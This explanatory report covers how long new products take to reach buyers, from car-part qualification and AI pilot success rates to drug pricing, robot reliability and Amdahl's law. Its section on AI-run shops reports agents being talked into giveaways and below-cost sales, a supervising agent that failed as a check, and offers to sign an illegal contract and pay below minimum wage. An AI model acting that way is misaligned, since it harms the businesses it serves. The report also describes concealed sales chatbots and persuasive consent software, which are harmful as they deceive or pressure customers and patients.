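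Sharing data is another way to save time. Wichita State University runs a database of qualified aerospace materials. An aircraft maker can choose one and show that its own version is equivalent, which is quicker and cheaper than qualifying a material from scratch. A new AI-designed material has no such record, so it has to be enough of an improvement to justify the extra testing. M54 met that standard because the new hook shanks lasted more than twice as long in tests and the Navy expected to save $3 million.

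### Qualifying a car part

Car makers use a standard procedure called the production part approval process (PPAP). The supplier assembles up to 18 items of evidence, which Assembly's *Understanding PPAP* lists. Roughly, the steps are:

1. List the ways the design and the production process could fail, and plan how to prevent each one.
2. Check that the measuring instruments are accurate.
3. Make a trial run and adjust the process.
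4. Make parts at full production speed, for the customer's quality staff to review.
5. Send the customer parts from that run, with a signed warrant that links them to a particular design, material and process.
6. Wait for the customer to measure and test them.

The production part approval process (PPAP) takes a few weeks to several months, according to CoLab's *How long does the PPAP process typically take*. A minor change may need only a new warrant, while a new product needs a new production run and new samples.

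Electronic parts also have to survive ageing tests. Some car chips must run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C (Microcontroller Tips' *What does automotive qualification mean*). The heat speeds up many kinds of failure, by a factor that engineers estimate as:

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

Here E is the energy needed to start the failure, often about 0.7 electronvolts, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins. For a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, the factor is about 78, so six weeks in the oven simulate nearly nine years of continuous use. The test reveals little about failures that heat doesn't speed up, such as cracks from vibration, which need separate tests.

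Design and qualification together can take less than two years. Electronic Design's *Designing for Automotive* describes a custom chip for electric cars that was designed and certified in that time, with tests on chips from three production lots.

### Comparing software on thousands of users

An online shop can test a new version of its website by showing it to a random half of its visitors. Suppose 3.0% of visitors buy something now, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 3.3%. It needs about 54,000 visitors per group, by the formula used earlier for yes-or-no results in clinical trials. A shop with 50,000 visitors a day gets enough for both groups in just over two days, but it would be wise to run the test for at least a week because people shop differently at weekends.

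If the new version does worse, the shop can withdraw it within minutes. Software companies can therefore test ideas that will probably fail, so AI that produces many more ideas is more useful to them than to a steel maker. But a short test shows only how customers respond at first. A pushier page may sell more this week but lose customers over the following year.

This method also doesn't work when the customer is a hospital that will buy one records system and keep it for ten years. Such customers usually try the product in a pilot.

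### What to agree before a pilot

In a pilot, the customer uses the product in one part of its business for a limited time, often two or three months. The seller and the customer should agree beforehand what they will measure, what result is good enough and when the customer will decide.

Suppose a wholesaler wants to try software that reads invoices. It handles 100,000 a year, and a clerk's time costs $36 an hour, or $0.60 a minute. Saving one minute per invoice is therefore worth $60,000 a year. If the software costs $90,000 a year, it has to save 1.5 minutes per invoice to pay for itself. The agreement could then be:

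- The wholesaler will measure the average clerk time per invoice, including time spent correcting the software, and compare it with the time of clerks who work without it.
- The software passes if it saves at least two minutes and payment errors don't rise.
- Ten weeks after the start, the finance director will either buy it at the agreed price or end the pilot.

Without a threshold, a saving of 1.2 minutes would look like a success, although the wholesaler would lose $18,000 a year by buying the software. A pilot with no decision date can also continue for months while the seller supports it without pay.

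The wholesaler should choose at random which clerks use the software, since volunteers tend to be keener and better with computers. It should also record how much help the seller's engineers give, because results from a pilot with two engineers in the room are a poor guide to how the product will do after they leave.

### How many pilots lead to a purchase

*The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally and colleagues, found that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The best-known figure on AI pilots, a 95% failure rate, comes from the same study. It alarmed investors in August 2025, but it includes all the organisations that never ran a pilot.

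The researchers also counted a tool as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. A tool that a company bought and found mildly useful would count as a failure. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, and if the percentages come from those interviews, 5% is only two or three organisations.

The timing of the research probably lowered the figure further. It ran from January to June 2025, but large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so many pilots that had not succeeded by June were presumably still running.

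People often cite the same report for the claim that tools bought from outside succeed twice as often as those a company builds itself (67% against 33%). Those rates are hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 5%, or even 25%. They may not be success rates, since they add up to 100% and one chart labels almost identical numbers as shares of deployments.

Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) advises readers to consider who produced the report, because Project NANDA, the MIT group behind it, develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends that technology as part of the solution. Fortune also cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. S&P Global (2025) and *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the consultancy ISG, give other counts.

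| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | Organisations that piloted a task-specific tool and succeeded | 25% |
| Challapally and colleagues | Organisations that piloted a general chatbot and put it to use | About 80% |
| Capgemini | AI pilots that reached production | 12% |
| S&P Global | Companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before production | 42%, up from 17% |
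| S&P Global | Trial projects that the average organisation scrapped | 46% |
| ISG | High-priority uses of AI in full production | 31%, double the 2024 share |

The 42% is the share of companies that abandoned most of their projects, though Fortune reports it as the share of pilots that companies abandoned. ISG counts only uses that a company had made a priority, which leaves out many weak ideas. All of these figures predate the much more capable models of 2026.

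A low success rate isn't necessarily bad, either, because a company that tries five tools for the same job and buys the best one has an 80% failure rate. Until it has its own figures, a start-up planning its sales can reasonably assume that between a quarter and a half of serious pilots will lead to a purchase.

### Setting a price

The most a business will pay depends on what the product saves or earns. Suppose a machine saves a factory $100,000 a year, and the owner wants to recover the full cost within two years. The owner can then spend up to $200,000. If installation, training and lost production cost $60,000, the machine can't cost more than $140,000. A seller who makes the machine easier to install can therefore charge more for it, even if it works no better.

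The seller's costs set the lower limit on the price, and the cost per machine is highest at the start. If the first machines cost $180,000 each to make, the company can sell them at a loss and hope that costs fall as output grows, or look for factories where the machine saves more. Many new technologies reached the market the second way. Early solar cells, for example, were far too expensive for houses, but satellite builders needed them and could afford them.

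### How payers decide about a medicine

A doctor chooses a medicine, the patient takes it, and a payer usually covers most of the cost. Approval doesn't oblige the payer to cover the medicine.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares a drug's benefits with its cost. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. For about two decades it normally accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra QALY, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000. Roughly:

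highest extra price = accepted cost per QALY × extra QALYs + savings on other care

If a drug gives the average patient 0.3 more QALYs than the existing treatment and saves £1,000 in hospital costs, then at £25,000 per QALY it can cost up to £8,500 more per patient than the treatment it replaces. A company that asks for £12,000 more will probably have to offer a confidential discount.

The formula depends on how much better the drug is than the treatment patients already get, and a trial against placebo can't show that directly. A company that plans only for the regulator may then lack the evidence the payer wants.

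American insurers mostly hire specialist companies to negotiate with drug makers for them. These companies offer a drug maker easier access to patients in return for a rebate. If several similar drugs exist, the negotiators can favour the one with the largest rebate and make doctors ask permission before prescribing the others.

In Germany, a company can sell a new medicine at its own price straight after approval, and a negotiated price applies from the seventh month. Many other countries negotiate the price first. In a 2025 survey by EFPIA, the drug industry's European federation, new medicines reached patients an average of 578 days after EU approval. The wait was about four months in Germany and more than two years in Portugal. AI could help a company prepare its case for each country, but much of the delay comes from disagreement over money.

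### Seven years to wide use

Entresto, a heart failure pill from the Swiss company Novartis, shows that even an excellent drug can spread slowly. In a trial of more than 8,000 patients, it cut by a fifth the risk of dying from heart disease or being hospitalized for heart failure, compared with enalapril, a standard treatment. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was so clear. The FDA approved the drug in July 2015.

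Worldwide sales of the drug were only $170 million in 2016. In a large US registry of heart failure patients who enrolled between late 2015 and 2017, only about one in eight of those eligible was taking it. Sales passed $1 billion in 2018 and reached $7.8 billion in 2024. They first exceeded half the 2024 figure in 2022, seven years after approval. Some of the later growth came from wider approved uses, so the delay in treating the original patients was probably somewhat shorter than seven years.

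Price was one obstacle. Entresto's US list price was about $4,500 a year, while enalapril cost a few dollars a month, and many insurers made doctors apply for permission to prescribe Entresto. In 2016 Novartis agreed with two insurers, Aetna and Cigna, to link the price to how well patients did. Doctors also had to switch patients from a treatment that seemed to be working, which meant stopping drugs like enalapril for 36 hours before starting Entresto, then raising the dose over several weeks.

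Companies persuade doctors through published trials, conferences, free samples and visits from sales representatives. US spending on marketing to health professionals was about $20 billion in 2016. The visits affect prescribing. In 2017 Ian Larkin and colleagues found that after 19 teaching hospitals restricted them, the market share of the promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points, from an average of 19.3%. Treatment guidelines from medical societies also influence doctors, but the committees that write them usually wait for strong evidence.

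AI could answer doctors' questions at any hour and help fill in insurers' forms. It might also make promotion more persuasive than the evidence justifies. The company remains responsible for what its software tells doctors about the drug, so it can't let a model generate claims that the company hasn't approved.

### AI salespeople

Machines could sell well even before today's language models, as long as customers didn't know they were machines. *Machines vs. Humans*, published in 2019, describes a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received tightly scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers also cut these calls short and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable.

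Hiding the use of AI from customers is a poor solution. Since 2019, California has banned companies from misleading people about a bot's identity in order to sell to them online, and the EU's AI Act also requires disclosure. Customers who find out later may stop trusting the company.

An online retailer hosted the largest recent tests between September 2023 and June 2024. Researchers tried seven uses of generative AI, including search, product descriptions and a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, and randomly assigned shoppers or products to them. The chatbot did best, raising sales by 16.3% and the share of visits that ended in a purchase by 21.7%, according to Columbia Business School. If both figures describe the same shoppers, the average purchase was about 4% smaller. The extra sales came mostly from hesitant shoppers deciding to buy, rather than from shoppers spending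 more.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports that four of the seven uses raised sales. Returns did not increase and customer ratings did not fall, which suggests that the AI wasn't pushing people into purchases they regretted. Less experienced shoppers gained the most. An important difference from the 2019 study is that these shoppers had come to the site themselves, while the earlier customers received an unsolicited call.

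People may also have become more comfortable with machines. Almost half of online shoppers in a survey of three countries had used AI to research their latest purchase (PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor*). The same article describes AI voice agents in shops, which some customers said were easier to talk to than staff, but OpenAI chose these customers' comments, so they are weak evidence. Someone should repeat the 2019 experiment with a current model, since its 79.7% may no longer be accurate.

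### When AI runs the whole shop

Answering questions is only part of selling. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

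Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools nearly eliminated loss-making weeks in the second phase. One of the most useful changes was a simple rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour was a poor check on Claudius because both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses.

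Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported thefts, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too generous in business. Anthropic's staff were unusually determined customers, but outsiders did at least as much damage. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock (PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026)).

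Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened businesses to the public. In April 2026 it gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. But within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales (Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks Mona lost track of earlier orders because it could only consider a limited amount of text at once, and those orders had dropped out of it.

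By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). The café had taken in roughly $200 a day in its first month. Unless the average sale in November was more than $20, daily revenue had fallen, perhaps because the novelty had worn off.

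Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has had similar trouble. A reporter who visited in September 2026 found no customers and nothing useful to buy (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). The shop's AI manager, Luna, had fired a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026).

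Newer models have not yet solved the problem. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, despite selling nothing (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The ranking rewards doing very little. The test is also harsh, since few human founders make a profit in three days and the rules banned contacting strangers to sell to them.

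Many new cafés fail, and none of these experiments included a similar business run by a person, so they can't show how much of the loss the AI caused. The experiments do suggest that agents are already better at administration, such as handling permits and suppliers, than at choosing something people want and attracting customers. For now, a company would do better to use AI to answer customers' questions than to let it set prices without limits.

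### How fast companies are buying AI

AI tools need no factory and usually no approval, so their spread shows how long customers take to buy when little else delays a sale. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, four years after the launch of ChatGPT. The share was just under 4% in autumn 2023, but part of the rise is due to the Census Bureau broadening its question since then. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is now above 60%.

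Companies can use an AI tool without profiting from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. The models improved greatly over that year, so their ability was probably not the main limit on profit. A company that saves each employee an hour a day gains little profit unless it does more business, hires fewer people or spends less on outside firms.

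Employees often start using AI tools before their employers buy them. Challapally and colleagues found that people at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Company purchases therefore understate how much people use AI, but an employee's use of a personal account doesn't give the seller a company order.

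The slow spread of new methods may be a wider problem for the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that US firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, and still turn ideas into growth about as well. Yet firms in general have been growing more slowly. EIG suggests this may be partly because new methods now spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest, an explanation that Fort and colleagues did not test. If it is right, a large increase in new ideas from AI would do less for growth than its size suggests.

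### Signs that sales won't follow

A pilot is likely to end without a decision if nobody at the customer owns it. The person who arranged it may be an enthusiast in an innovation department, with no budget and no authority over the people who would use the product. The seller should ask at the first meeting who will sign the order and which budget will pay for it, so that if nobody knows, the seller learns this before sending engineers.

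Praise without orders is easy to mistake for progress. People are polite about new products, especially free ones, and saying "we would definitely use this" commits them to nothing. A deposit or a paid pilot is much better evidence of demand, and a repeat order is better still. The Navy, for example, ordered 40 of QuesTek's hook shanks and then another 20. A start-up with 30 admiring visitors a month and no deposits should change the product or the price before it builds a bigger factory.

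The third sign is a buyer who is not the user. A law firm described by Challapally and colleagues spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but one of its lawyers kept using ChatGPT for drafting because the tool's summaries were rigid and she couldn't refine them. The seller could have counted the firm as a success until the contract came up for renewal. It would find the problem in time to fix it by checking how many intended users still open the product in the second month, after training has ended.

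## Which work can be automated and which needs people

AI already helps choose experiments, match patients to trials, draft applications and answer customers' questions, but people still work at every step between a research result and a sale. Judging whether machines could take over a job starts with splitting it into tasks, because a single clinic visit may involve five or six. The next step is to check each task against five reasons for keeping a person.

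| Why the task needs a person | What would remove the reason | Would more intelligence alone remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A human body is what the company is testing | Models that reliably predict results in people | Not soon, since the models need human results to learn from |
| The task needs hands | Better robots, or a method with less handwork | Partly |
| The law requires an accountable person | A change in the law | No |
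| The other party prefers or trusts a person | A change in preference, usually through experience | Partly, if the service is good enough to win people over |
| Someone on site knows things that nobody has written down | Recording or measuring them | Partly, once the records exist |

A task needs a person as long as at least one reason for using a person still applies. In a clinical trial's blood test, for example, the patient has to be there because the trial is about the patient's body. A nurse draws the blood because nurses know from experience how to find a difficult vein and patients probably prefer them to a machine. Even a robot that drew blood perfectly would be of little use if patients refused it. An instrument can analyse the sample and software can file the result, but if the result looks dangerous, a doctor who is responsible for the patient has to decide what to do.

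### How the reasons work in practice

Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make trial volunteers harder to find by producing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients. Suppose 20 patients with a disease volunteer each month and a trial needs 350, so recruitment takes about 17 months. If researchers divide the disease into ten equally common types and develop a drug for each, every trial gets two volunteers a month and takes more than 14 years to recruit 350. A drug aimed at one type should work better, so its trial would need fewer patients, but its effect would have to be about 3.2 times as large (√10) to bring recruitment back to 17 months.

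The law often requires a person even where software could do most of the work. In the European Union, a "qualified person" with required training must certify each batch of a medicine before the company can sell it. In the United States, the ethics board for a drug trial must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist. A model couldn't legally take over either job, even if it did the work better than people. But it could prepare the evidence well enough for one person to responsibly certify many more batches.

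People's preference for a doctor over a computer can change without any new law. In an experiment published in 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would. In other experiments, people objected much less to a computer if it advised a doctor who made the final decision. People who now ask chatbots about their symptoms may feel differently.

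Unwritten knowledge is easy to overlook because the people who have it may not know that it matters. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and none succeeded from written instructions alone.

Fogbank, a classified material in US nuclear warheads, is a more extreme case. When the government restarted production in the 2000s, engineers followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers seem not to have known this, so they couldn't have written it down. A very capable AI might have suspected an impurity sooner, but someone would still have had to measure it.

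### Needing a person and needing time

Some tasks take a long time but involve hardly any work. If a patient in a one-year trial visits the clinic once a month for two hours, the visits take up 24 of the year's 8,760 hours. Automating all of them would make the trial cheaper, but the results would still take a year. Similarly, a technician may spend ten minutes feeding a cell culture and then wait two days for it to grow.

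A useful test is whether ten times as many workers would finish sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers what would limit the speed of their own projects. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite time, and another mentioned an experiment that measured an effect three months after treatment. More nurses could finish taking the blood samples sooner, as long as the 200 people were available, but more workers could not shorten the three months without changing what the experiment measured.

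People can shorten queues, even though the delay can look like waiting for biology. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review of a paper took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Reading twice as fast would save about three hours per round, while an AI reviewer that started the same day could save most of the 17 weeks if the journal accepted its judgement. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average and probably also includes a lot of queueing.

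### What robots can do with their hands

Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, mostly to repeat a few movements on one product. This pays only if the product sells in large numbers. If a machine built for one product costs $300,000 and saves $2 per unit, the company must make 150,000 units to get its money back. A general-purpose robot could move from one product to the next, so it would be especially useful for prototypes, pilot lines and small first orders.

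The best recent factory result comes from a model Google DeepMind released in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into a robot's movements. The company tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the US company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and packed them in the order the line needed them, with 96% success. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

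Suppose a line needs 5,000 brackets a day. With a 96% success rate, the robot fails 200 times, or about once every five minutes over two eight-hour shifts. Picking every bracket by hand, at ten seconds each, takes about 14 hours of labour a day. Sorting out the robot's failures, at two minutes each, takes nearly seven hours, so the robot saves only about half the labour. At 99.9%, there would be five failures a day, which would take ten minutes to fix. Errors that nobody notices, such as the wrong bracket in a tray, could cost far more than fixing the failures at either rate.

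It also matters whether the 96% is measured per bracket or per tray of ten. At 96% per bracket, a tray would be entirely right only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), while 96% per tray would mean the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time. The number of trials matters too, since 48 successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true rate from 86% to more than 99%.

Success also falls when a robot has to do several things in a row. 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026) reports that Apple researchers tested a control system on a humanoid in six unfamiliar places, and it succeeded in 91% of 360 tests of single tasks. In 30 tests of combined tasks, it succeeded 70% of the time. It succeeded in only five of ten tests when it had to duck past an obstacle, walk to a target and push a box. If three independent steps each succeed 91% of the time, all three will succeed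 in about 75% of attempts, which accounts for much of the drop.

Robots are improving quickly but unevenly. In July 2026, the previous Google DeepMind model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the November model raised the success rate for closing a toolbox from 0% to 93%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

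*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the robot's performance, which fell only slightly on the real Mercedes-Benz line. Apptronik sells the robot, so Cardenas has an interest in the claim, but if he is right, a company could retrain one for a new product in about the time it takes to make a mould.

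General language models can also control robots, although they are trained mainly on other things. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

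That average is of little use to a factory because success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor in all ten attempts, while no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A factory should ask for the success rate on the task it wants done, measured over far more than ten attempts. After ten successes in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, which would mean about 1,300 failures a day on the line with 5,000 brackets.

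These results also show that a smarter model can plan better and recover from more mistakes, but the robot still needs good sensors and fine control. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained to move the robot. Apple's robot relies mainly on its camera and does worse when it cannot see an object it is touching, so the researchers want to add a sense of touch.

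### How much faster could a research project go?

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated in August 2025 how much AI and robots could speed up a whole biomedical research project. They divided research into nine tasks, of which only carrying out the experiments is mainly physical. From 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications, they judged a twofold speed-up realistic for the AI of the time. For much more advanced systems, they assumed 25-fold for physical tasks and 100-fold for cognitive ones, such as reading, planning and analysis. The table applies these speed-ups to their example of a three-year project, with times in months.

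| | Cognitive work | Physical work | Waiting for biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Twofold gain | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 100-fold cognitive and 25-fold physical gain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 |

The share of the project spent waiting for biological processes grows from a twelfth to about five-sixths. If the cognitive work alone became 100 times as fast, the project would still take about a year.

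The 100-fold gain comes from tasks that suit AI unusually well. In one, an AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for a person. The estimate applies the same gain to all cognitive work, including peer review, where much of the time is spent waiting in queues. A company developing a product could avoid some of this waiting because it doesn't have to publish its results before taking the next step.

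The eight researchers, who had all led or coordinated studies in leading journals, were sceptical about the largest gains. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the estimate too high. Seven of the eight said the same about carrying out experiments, and seven about coming up with hypotheses. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval and writing papers. All eight thought that scientists' ability to take up new tools would limit progress at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

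Eight people are a very small sample, and they answered before the current models existed. Their doubts about hypotheses look weaker now that AI agents have found an unfamiliar enzyme system in 21 hours and, in the aptamer study, worked out why a whole round of designs had failed. Their doubts about experiments remain more convincing. An AI agent can now set up a chemistry laboratory, but its quantum dots still took eight hours to form. The concern about uptake is consistent with the slow spread of AI through businesses.

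### What would remain at each step

In the table below, the second column lists tasks that at least some companies have already automated, often with a person checking the result.

| Step | Automated now | What better robots would add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and designing a candidate | Literature searches, design, ranking | Very little | Deciding which problem is worth solving (preference) |
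| Prototypes | Choosing experiments; routine mixing and measuring, as in self-driving laboratories | Refilling, repairs and work with unfamiliar equipment | Time for cells to grow, animals to age and parts to wear out (biology and physics) |
| Manufacturing | Process control, fault detection, scheduling | Sorting parts, loading machines and changing over between small orders | Batch certificates for medicines in the EU (law); storage tests (chemistry) |
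| Clinical trials | Matching patients' records, drafting reports | Preparing samples and perhaps drawing blood | Volunteers, treatment and follow-up (biology); ethics boards and responsible doctors (law) |
| Approval | Drafting, searching past applications, checking numbers | Some measurements during factory inspections | The company's signature and the official's decision (law) |
| Customer trials | Data analysis, some simulation | Loading test equipment and measuring parts | Ageing tests (physics); a customer who trusts the product (preference) |
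| Sales | Answering questions, filling in forms | Delivery, installation and repairs | Some buyers' wish to deal with a person (preference) |

Better robots would help most in laboratories and factories, and little in design or approval. Many entries in the last column involve little labour, so a drug company could automate nearly all the work on a new medicine and still launch it only somewhat sooner.

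### Obtaining a patient's informed consent

People disagree about how much of the consent process AI should handle. Before joining a trial, a patient has to understand what will happen and agree freely. Staff explain the trial, answer questions, check that the patient has understood, watch for confusion or pressure, and record the decision. The decision belongs to the patient, or to a legal representative if the patient can't make it. The staff's tasks don't require physical work, so better robots wouldn't help automate them.

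The law is the clearest obstacle to automating informed consent, and a more intelligent model would still have to follow it. EU rules require an interview with a qualified member of the trial team. FDA guidance from 2016 allows patients to go through an electronic explanation, even at home, but doesn't let the doctor in charge delegate to the software the authority to obtain consent.

The present way of explaining trials to participants should change because it works badly. In 2015 Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues combined the results of 103 studies and found that only about half of trial participants understood that chance would decide which treatment they got. A language model can explain this at any hour, in the patient's own language and as often as the patient likes, and then have the patient explain it back.

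A 2004 review by James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel offers some support for keeping a human in the conversation. It found that longer one-to-one talks improved understanding more reliably than videos and computer programs. But those programs couldn't hold a conversation, so the review doesn't show whether patients needed a person or just a chance to ask questions. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning patients to a nurse or a current AI model, then testing their understanding.

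Software has more trouble dealing with pressure on patients to join a trial. A nurse may notice that a patient looks at her husband before every answer, or that she is agreeing only to please her doctor. The company that controls the software also needs volunteers, and a persuasive model could talk people into joining. Before approving such a model, an ethics board could test it on actors playing patients, including some who should refuse because of their circumstances, and count how many it persuades.

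For now, it is probably best for a model to explain the trial and check the patient's understanding, and for a trained person to meet the patient before they decide whether to take part. Legislators could reasonably relax the rules first for low-risk studies, such as a comparison of two approved skin creams.

Fully automating the explanation of a trial to patients would save very little time. Suppose staff on rentosertib's Phase 3 trial spend two hours explaining it to each patient, and five patients hear the explanation for every one of the 320 who join. Each of the 47 centres would then spend about 68 hours on these conversations over 19 months of recruitment, or less than an hour a week. Many patients will also want a few days to decide whether to join, and no one should hurry them.

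## How much sooner a product arrives when research speeds up

Adding up the times of the steps that have to wait for one another shows how much sooner a product will arrive. When steps run side by side, only the longest counts. A quicker storage test for a drug, for example, would rarely bring the launch forward, because these tests usually run during the trials.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients: four for research and animal tests, seven for clinical trials and the gaps between them, and one for approval. If AI made the research and animal tests ten times as fast, they would take 0.4 years and the whole process would take 8.4. If they became instant, the process would still take eight years.

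The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In 1967 he pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work gets. In the example p is 4/12 and s is 10, so the overall speed-up is about 1.43 and the product takes about 12 ÷ 1.43 = 8.4 years. The overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 1.5 here, however large s becomes.

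| Change | Research (years) | Trials (years) | Approval (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Research ten times as fast | 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 8.4 |
| Research instant | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Trials twice as fast | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Research ten times and trials twice as fast | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.9 |

Doubling the speed of trials saves nearly as much time as making research ten times as fast. Once research takes 0.4 years, speeding it up another tenfold saves about four months.

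The same law applies within the research step. The eight biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues questioned had led projects that lasted 72 months on average, including 52 months of cognitive work such as analysis and writing. If AI did that work 100 times as fast and nothing else changed, a project would take 20.5 months, which is 3.5 times as fast. If the four years of research in the example divide up in the same way, the drug would arrive after 9.1 years, and the whole path would be only 1.3 times as fast.

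Fields differ in how much of their work AI can speed up. Duraisamy guesses that the share is about 90% in pure mathematics, which limits the overall speedup to 10 times, and 30% in commercial aviation, which limits it to about 1.4 times. Tomašev and colleagues also expect fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how well they remove bottlenecks in testing. Duraisamy adds that the shares could change as AI improves. For example, if a model predicted metal fatigue well enough to replace most physical tests of a wing, AI could speed up much more than 30% of the work.

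### Latency, throughput and success

Amdahl's law limits how much sooner a single product can be finished (latency). The number of products finished per year (throughput) can rise much more. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with more processors often tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which can get through more routine problems in the same time. Drug companies could run ten times as many trials, each as long as before, if they had the money, the trial sites and the volunteers.

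The success rate matters separately from both. At the phase success rates Chancellor reports, about 15 programmes have to enter Phase 1 for each one that wins approval. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate from 28% to 56% would halve that number.

| Programmes needed per approval | Entering Phase 1 | Entering Phase 2 | Entering Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At current rates | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
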